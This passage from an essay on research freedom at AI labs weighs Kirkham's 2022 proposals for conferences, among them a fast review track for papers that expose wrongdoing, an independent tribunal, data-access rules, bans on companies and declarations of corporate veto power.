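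Two objections remain. The first is that managers might still avoid risky research, although delay and careful editing make publication less harmful to the lab. In the earlier example, that was enough to make the study worth running. The second is that someone who believes research belongs to the firm can accept the clause when a lab offers it freely, but would object to a law imposing it, however the law is worded.

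### What conferences could enforce

The clause would take effect only if a lab or legislature adopted it. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) instead proposes action by the field's conferences and professional bodies, which could act without either. The paper is an argument with no new data, and most of it concerns university academics who depend on company money, but several of its proposals would also affect company employees.

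The most useful proposal for a lab's scientist is a special review track for papers that uncover wrongdoing or a serious fault. Kirkham gives four reasons for it. Reviewers may work for the company that the paper criticises, or for a competitor. A false accusation does unusual harm, so the checking has to be better than usual. A rejection normally means months of delay, which can destroy a paper's value. And some scientists are in effect whistleblowers, but are normally expected to give their names. Kirkham would pay reviewers to work quickly and to a high standard, using money that professional bodies now spend on things like lavish conference entertainment.

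Fast expert review of a paper's accuracy would fill a gap in the model clause, under which the outside experts judge only what the paper must leave out. Such reviewers could have caught the mistaken carbon estimate that the ordinary reviewers missed in Gebru's paper. Anonymity would help much less, because a company can usually work out which of its few scientists ran an experiment on an unreleased model.

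Kirkham also wants an independent tribunal, like those that hear freedom of information cases, to examine whether a company working with scientists had skewed the data it supplied or steered them away from awkward questions. Kirkham acknowledges that such tribunals can be politically biased or lack technical knowledge, so the clause's panel of experts would probably be better at judging a technical objection. But a tribunal could examine research that never reached a draft, which the panel would never see.

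Another proposal would work against safety publication. Kirkham argues that conferences should refuse a paper if other qualified academics cannot get fair access to the data or systems behind it, because nobody can then check the results or detect cherry-picking. A paper on an unreleased model would fail that test, even though the lab's exclusive access is the main reason to publish it. A conference could accept such a paper if an outside evaluator had checked the result inside the lab.

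The toughest proposal is to bar companies that do not respect academic freedom from submitting papers or sitting on the committees that choose them. Kirkham cites Google's order to withdraw Gebru's paper, which Kirkham thinks took over the job of peer review. Some conferences refused Google's money after the dispute. But a ban would have little effect on a lab that already prefers blog posts, and it would shut out the scientists it was meant to help, including one whose managers had approved her paper.

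Conferences could instead require every author from a company to declare whether the company could have vetoed the paper and whether it cut anything that affects the conclusions. Medical journals went further and refused studies whose sponsor could block publication. An open lab would lose nothing by making the declaration, and readers could discount a reassuring result from a lab that had kept its veto.
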